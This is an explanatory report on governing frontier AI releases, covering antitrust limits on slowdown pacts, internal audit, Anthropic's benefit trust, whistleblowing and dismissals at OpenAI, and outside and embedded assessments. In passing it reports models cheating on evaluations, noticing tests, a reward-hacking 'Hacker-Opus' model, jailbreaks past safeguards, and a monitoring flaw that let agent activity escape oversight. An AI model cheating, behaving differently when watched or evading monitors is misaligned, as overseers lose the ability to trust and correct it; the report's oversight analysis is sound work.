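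Critics see Amodei's call for a common limit as evidence of self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would protect Anthropic and other established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The call alone doesn't show his motives, because a worried executive and one protecting a lead would both want a common limit. The details of a rule would be better evidence, since expensive audits for every developer would burden newcomers most, while a limit on only the most capable models would leave most of them alone.

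Competition law is an immediate obstacle to rivals agreeing to slow development. Such an agreement can look like one to restrict output, which risks violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, both statements became part of a lawsuit, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Four consumers used the companies' public statements to accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*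 (2026).

AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" but supports safety talks with a different structure. Without an exemption, a company that coordinates a delay with its rivals takes a legal risk that it would avoid by deciding alone.

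China limits how far American companies could slow down, even if they agreed to do so. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), Amodei would slow development only as much as the American lead allows, and would protect that lead by continuing to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. A nine-month lead would allow up to nine months of delay in total across all models. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk doubts that research will slow but says that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave the risks of internal use in place.

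It is also uncertain whether companies would keep a voluntary agreement. In Gan's model they would not, because each company gains by speeding up while the others wait, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. Fudenberg and Koh show that companies could restrain themselves if the danger to their own profits were great enough, but only if they can see each other's progress. The evaluators in Amodei's first step might therefore make his second step more realistic, if those evaluators could share what they learned.

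The agreement that companies did sign, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, covers safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. At a meeting on 3 December, the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

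In Gan's model, such measures can reduce risk without removing the pressure to hurry. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster. If they also followed a common rule on pace, it would be about 4%.

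## Independence, dissent and accountability inside the firm

A company under pressure to launch can still ask some of its staff to resist that pressure. They are more likely to succeed if nobody can punish them for an unwelcome finding and someone holds the decision-maker to account.

A named person is accountable for a decision when they must explain it to someone who can obtain the facts, judge them and impose a consequence. This definition follows a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive launches on 1 June despite the trial ratio of 2.4. She is accountable to the board if its members can read the trial data, decide whether her reasons were good enough, and cut her pay or dismiss her. If they see only her summary, they can still dismiss her, but they lack the facts to judge whether they should.

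Responsibility, transparency and liability are different. Responsibility means having a task. The scientist who runs Larkfield's trial is responsible for its quality even if nobody asks her about it. Transparency means others can see what happened, but Larkfield could publish the ratio without anyone having the power to act on it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or breaking a rule. It often falls on the company, so the executive who made the decision may keep her job and her bonus.

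Two employees warned OpenAI's executives, who were responsible for security, about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report, according to which the employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats later complained that OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to a letter from Casar.

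### Three lines inside a company

Banks and other large firms often divide risk control among three groups, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the three lines model. In an AI company, the product and research teams would own the risks they create. A separate risk function would challenge their work, and internal auditors would check both groups and report to the board.

At Larkfield, the engineers would run the biology trial and build the classifier. The risk staff would ask whether the novices resembled real users, and could recommend a delay. Months later, the auditors would check whether the risk staff had seen all the data and whether the chief executive had followed the January rule. The auditors would have no say in the launch, so they would never audit their own decision.

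Risk and product groups need different managers as well as different names. The reported move of OpenAI's Preparedness staff into existing teams may have blurred the line between the two.

Banks had all three groups before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that this structure had given banks a misplaced sense of security. It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk staff and auditors lacked the status to challenge the people making money. A company can therefore adopt the structure and still have reviewers who lack the power to refuse anything.

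### A proposal for internal audit

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out how the auditors' part might operate. They note that AI companies pay outsiders to test models and certify security, but they see little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies follow their own safety frameworks. They describe three levels of audit:

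| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect real abilities and classifiers block harmful output | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection of the weights | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Release gates, board oversight, escalation and overrides | Slowly | Low |

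The governance audit bears most directly on release decisions. It also costs least, because it relies on interviews and documents. But a company can have well-documented governance while its technology is failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written procedures but failed to repair a known software flaw, which attackers exploited in 2017. They therefore recommend combining the levels of audit.

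A chief audit executive would run the audits and propose a plan for the board to approve. The auditors would report to the board and work outside the product and safety teams, and their pay would not depend on a launch. A company could employ them, hire an outside firm or mix the two. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief who can bring in specialists, because outside auditors look more independent but need access to secrets that a company may not want to share. Some companies change their approach over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

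The auditors' conclusions depend on the evidence they see. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and system documents show how it designed its controls. Auditors also need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow those designs under pressure. For some questions, they need test results or logs. If the company withholds this evidence, the auditors should say that they can offer only limited assurance.

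An audit is usually too slow to act as a release gate. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so there would be about three releases between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the time between releases. But an auditor can discover, for example, that the company ignored its own rule at each of the last three launches, and tell the board before the fourth.

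The proposal has other weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. Few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Auditors recruited from a company's safety team may check controls they helped design, unless the company makes them wait before auditing that work. Frequent audits also take time from the engineers who fix problems. And an auditor who reports to the board depends on the board to act.

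### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Most boards answer to shareholders, who lose money when the company delays a product. Anthropic has tried to make its board less dependent on shareholders through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's amended share prospectus says there should be five trustees, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

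Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust had filled three of its four seats with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive breaks ties, so while the trust's fourth seat was vacant, its three directors could have voted together against a release and still lost to Dario Amodei's casting vote. Filling the seat would give the trust's directors a majority of four to three.

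The trust has no published power to veto a release or dismiss the chief executive, whereas OpenAI's board committee can halt a release itself. The trust would have to elect directors willing to take those steps and remove any who were not. This is a slow way to stop a launch that may be only weeks away, though executives may act more carefully if they know the trust can replace directors. The trust's most direct link to safety decisions is probably the board's safety and risk committee, which consists of Liddell and Narasimhan, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

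The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

It is harder to say who could override the trust, because its governing agreement is not public. loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders overrule the trust, and the trust's share can't be converted into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. loops presumes that the private agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust described a similar mechanism, under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

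Anthropic's seven co-founders now control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. If overriding the trust took 75% of the vote and the founders' votes counted, outside investors could not do it without the founders, and the founders would need about half of the remaining votes. The trust would then be well protected against investors but less so against the founders, whom it is meant to check.

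A board may be unable to enforce a decision even when it clearly has the power to make it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft and most of the staff objected, and he was back within a week. Two directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later concluded that self-governance "will not suffice" even with every advantage, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. Anthropic's trustees could face the same resistance from staff who own shares and from companies that supply its computing power.

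### Boeing's employees as certifiers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees. They acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing selected, managed and paid them.

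The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months. Its final report, from September 2020, describes Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators had also found signs of undue pressure on the employees.

The House committee found that important information had stayed inside the company. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew of the result. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing did not submit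 certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA certification engineers were unaware of it.

In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. The acquittal illustrates how hard it can be to hold an individual accountable for information that a large company withheld.

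Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who does this work and by banning interference with the people who do it. Boeing also reorganised its certification unit. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that the new arrangement was better but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs. An AI company that gives its reviewers a separate manager should therefore also decide who sets their pay.

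The comparison with Boeing makes AI companies look better than they should in one respect. Boeing's employees exercised a regulator's authority, which the FAA could take back, and the FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash. An AI company's reviewers mostly exercise authority that the company gave them. In other respects the comparison makes AI companies look worse than they should. The FAA had detailed standards for an aircraft whose design would change slowly, whereas a safety reviewer at an AI company may have to judge an ability that nobody knows how to measure. Calling every uncertain judgement about a model concealment would be unfair, but people in either industry could fail to pass on a known result.

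### Dissent as information

A board rarely has time to examine a model itself, so it has to rely on objections from staff. Suppose that five reviewers at Larkfield examine a model with a serious flaw, and that each has an independent 30% chance of noticing it. If everyone who notices speaks up, the chance of at least one objection is:

1 − 0.70^5 ≈ 83%

If fear silences half of those who notice a problem, each reviewer has only a 15% chance of objecting, and the chance that at least one objects falls to 56%. If four in five keep quiet, it falls to 27%.

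Fear of objecting also makes reviewers' silence weaker evidence that a model is sound. Suppose the board starts with a 20% belief that the model is seriously flawed, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. If nobody objects, the board can lower its estimate to 4% when reviewers speak freely, but only to 10% when half of those who notice a flaw stay silent, and to about 16% when four in five do. A company that punishes one honest objector therefore makes every later clean review less reassuring, and executives may not notice because the reviews look the same.

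Some objections are mistaken, and others come from staff who oppose the whole project. Before deciding how much weight to give an objection, the board needs to know the evidence behind it and, preferably, the objector's record.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage the company, Vox reported in May of that year. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later disclosed the Bing test, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

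Altman said that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power to do so. OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees that it would not enforce the promises they had already made. The threat may still have kept employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not know that the company would back down.

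In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi described the letter as a call for a way to act when AI companies endanger safety.

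### Where staff can take a concern

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the company's policy on raising concerns to report a suspected violation. Staff can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive details. An engineer who had seen an alarming result could use that summary to check whether the result had reached the group.

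In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a process for reporting violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Because that officer helped decide on releases, complaints about the officer were to go to board members. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. California law now requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel.

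Even when a warning reaches executives, someone still has to act on it. The two employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring reached senior executives by email. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with the company described years of complaints to its leaders and board about how easily outsiders could obtain its secrets. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. A spokesperson said OpenAI invested heavily in security and had recently acted on the risks it identified. One source said that in August an executive had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

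### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Over the summer, Balesni had argued inside the company for an industry agreement to keep models' written reasoning visible to people. He discussed the idea with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak about it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt also worked on that investigation. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

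On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. It found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

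OpenAI says the employees it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokesperson also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

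The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Balesni called the stated reason a pretext. Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no written explanation and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

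The sequence of events fits both accounts. OpenAI began its inquiry after a news story about a closely guarded design, so it had a reason to investigate unrelated to anyone's views about safety. It also had broader reason to worry about its secrets. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But the three researchers were prominent internal critics, and two of them had helped with an investigation that embarrassed the company. The reasons they say they were given do not describe a clear breach, and OpenAI has not published a stronger reason. thezvi, who is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical grounds for not sharing them.

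The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because they erased evidence that might have cleared the researchers or supported OpenAI's case. Korbak calls such messages ordinary security practice, and they do protect a conversation from anyone who steals a phone.

The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks each researcher mishandled, who received it, which rule this broke, or whether OpenAI ever found The Information's source. It is also not known whether the board examined the evidence before the dismissals, or how OpenAI had treated other staff who used Signal for work. Twenty House Democrats asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November. No reply seems to have been published by early December.

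The researchers' public letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models and let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. An internal OpenAI memo said the company "strongly" agreed. METR agreed in November to further work inside OpenAI, so one of the researchers' fears has not come true so far. Wang also feared that staff would not dare to be candid with those assessors, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That is harder to check, though Korbak has said that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns.

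OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets. As thezvi notes, the letter asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. With a written rule, employees would know before a conversation whether it was allowed, and others could judge afterwards whether the company had applied the rule fairly.

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Two disputed cases do not establish a policy of retaliation, but staff who remember the first will be slower to believe the company about the second.

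### Making refusal possible

Companies can protect the person who advises against a release by making her hard to remove. Larkfield could appoint its chief reviewer for three years and let only the board remove her, with written reasons. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommends similar protection for banks' chief risk officers in its 2015 governance principles. Under those principles, the board should approve the officer's removal, and the bank should disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

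Larkfield should also pay its reviewer in cash rather than shares, so that she doesn't lose money by recommending a delay. A company could still dismiss a tenured reviewer who leaked secrets, but it would first have to show directors the evidence. Tenure also protects a reviewer who blocks good products out of excessive caution or does poor work, so the board has to judge her performance, including her false alarms.

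She also needs to reach the board without going through the executives she may be criticising. The Challenger commission found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. At Larkfield, the reviewer could send her draft to the board committee and the chief executive at the same time, so that nobody could soften her findings before the directors read them. She could also meet the committee without executives present.

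A written dissent preserves an objection that might be overlooked in a meeting. Under a formal procedure at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a decision can submit a differing opinion to a panel that did not take part in the decision, and can propose candidates for one of the panel's places. OpenAI's September guidelines already call for a dissenting report when a team wants to continue a frontier training run, and the company could also ask for one before each release. Some staff may write dissents mainly to protect themselves, so each dissent should state what evidence would change the writer's mind.

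Finally, a company can record every recommendation that its leaders overrule, along with who made the decision, why, and a prediction that others can check, since even a bad decision may never lead to a disaster. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive overrules a proposed delay because she expects a new classifier to block 95% of dangerous requests. If it blocks 80% in September tests, the board can ask her to explain the gap and can decide whether to restrict the model.

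## Outside assessors: access, independence and the power to stop a release

Unlike outside assessors, reviewers inside a company depend on it for their jobs, however well the board protects them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) credits outside assessors with validating safety claims, guarding against blind spots and making risks more visible. But "independent review" can refer to any of four properties: access to the model and the systems around it, the expertise to interpret the findings, the freedom to publish them, or power over the release.

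An assessor can have some of these properties without the others. Virologists visiting Larkfield might see all the data from its biology trial and recognise that a ratio of 2.4 is alarming. But if their contract forbids them to publish and the chief executive can ignore them, they can't affect the launch on 1 June. A campaign group can publish whatever it likes but has not seen the data.

### Four kinds of outside review

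In a short pre-release test, a firm or nonprofit examines a model for a few days or weeks, usually over the internet. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a second version without safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about the results. This requirement did not prevent criticism, since the post still described the model's cheating. But assessors who need a company's approval have a reason to soften their wording before anyone asks them to.

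Outside assessors may also run out of time. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the firm's assessments, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo expected to learn little without further experiments, which would have taken too long. Apollo's refusal did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

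Governments test models too, mostly under voluntary agreements. The main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes soon tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. The American testers used jailbreaks that were already public to get past most of the safeguards they tried. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their report four weeks later.

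Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which most private assessors can't. Their findings can also lead to quick fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But a voluntary agreement gives a government no power to delay a launch, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI may not want to use such a power.

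Outsiders can also review a company's written case for accepting a risk. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, agreeing with the conclusion but criticising parts of the argument. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised outside reviews of its risk reports in some circumstances. In its May 2026 review of AI agents at four companies, METR went further and wrote the risk assessment itself. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on confidential answers from all four companies, but its text did not need their approval. METR stated that the report noted every company redaction that was important to its conclusions.

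In an embedded assessment, independent assessors work inside a company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. The table shows how each arrangement scores on the four properties.

| Arrangement | Access | Expertise | Freedom to publish | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
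| Short pre-release test | Low to medium | High within a speciality | Low to medium | None |
| Government testing | Medium | High, including classified knowledge | Medium | None under voluntary agreements |
| Review of a risk report | Medium | High on the argument, lower on live systems | Medium to high | None |
| Embedded assessment | Medium to high | High if the team is large enough | Low to high, depending on the contract | Indirect, through the board |

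Embedded assessment has the widest range of scores because companies and assessors negotiate its terms case by case.

### The argument for working inside the company

Most outside tests examine a finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Charnock and colleagues add that the risks of internal use depend on a company's live systems, which change often and are hard for an outsider to copy.

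METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 supports them. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity could escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The employee also found that the system did not monitor subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that within 24 hours.

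Tests of a finished model may also miss problems that were visible during training. Charnock and colleagues report that during one phase of training OpenAI's o3 model, the share of cases in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. An assessor who sees only the last checkpoint can't tell when such a change began or what caused it. A company's own tests can miss problems too. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a model that sought rewards by cheating, although the model readily took part in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack.

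Companies worry that embedded assessors will learn trade secrets and take them to rivals. The paper recommends company-owned devices, activity logs and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. It points out that working on site can be safer than remote access, which may require the company to send passwords and sensitive data over the internet.

The legal risk is harder to remove. An American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an assessor's notes could end up in court in the same way. While embedded assessment remains voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing assessment.

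The paper organises its proposals around seven design questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | Cover every option as a minimum |
| How should they gather evidence? | Systems, staff and documents | Combine them, with the same access as comparable employees |
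| How long should they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one or continuously | Continuously |
| When should a shorter review happen? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | On a schedule, and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree them in advance; the company gives reasons for any refusal |
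| What should the public see? | Nothing; a notice; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A senior safety employee, then the board, and later a government body |

Under these recommendations, assessors would control the text of their reports. The company could redact sensitive information, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. It would also have to publish a response to the assessors' recommendations.

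The paper does not propose letting assessors stop a release. It also leaves out pre-launch tests of the finished model, because these usually need only ordinary access. Embedded assessors would therefore influence a release mainly through what they told the board. With continuous access, they could report a serious problem within days, sooner than an annual auditor could.

### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

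In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team "ongoing access", desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk staff. Altman then promised assessors "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not seem to have published the terms of its programme or the names of its assessors, so outsiders can judge only what it promised. Its clearest practical step is still METR's three-week pilot, which came six months before the pledge. An ongoing programme takes longer to arrange than a short pilot, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic has changed its mind.

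### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had hosted outside assessors before Altman made his promise. Besides the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to test OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. They saw internal code and documents, talked to some technical staff and worked under escort on devices that never left the building. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose that it had done so.

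On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | Scope and length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls; six people for four months | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
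| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not detailed in OpenAI's summary | Not detailed in OpenAI's summary |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Researchers who can provide context | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

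Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that this work builds on earlier joint research with OpenAI. That research helps Apollo understand OpenAI's methods but also gives Apollo a working relationship to protect.

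METR can choose its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of a single contract. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted findings.

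The committee is the strongest link between these pilots and a release decision, because it can halt a release. Transluce's first report may arrive too late to affect any particular launch. But Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would also cover how test results influence releases.

Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. thezvi calls it "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work" and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work could still make models safer, but it does not give the public an independent assessment of OpenAI.

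### Whether OpenAI can hide an unfavourable finding

Press accounts of the Apollo pilot differ on this question, partly because they describe different contract terms on what Apollo can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, added that OpenAI had agreed not to conceal data merely because it was unfavourable.

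Other terms cover what Apollo can publish. According to Apollo, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". If a redaction removes the evidence behind a conclusion, Apollo can explain how this affects the conclusion and readers' ability to judge it.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or evidence such as logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but readers may learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something.

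OpenAI therefore can't suppress Apollo's findings just because they are embarrassing, though it can make them harder to verify. Transluce's contract is more restrictive because Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. If the most dangerous behaviour appeared only in a model OpenAI had not released, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

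Critics compare the pilots with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee with a complaint about her manager would probably not use that route.

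Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". thezvi objects that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that OpenAI decides too much of what the assessors investigate for the investigation to be truly independent.

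OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

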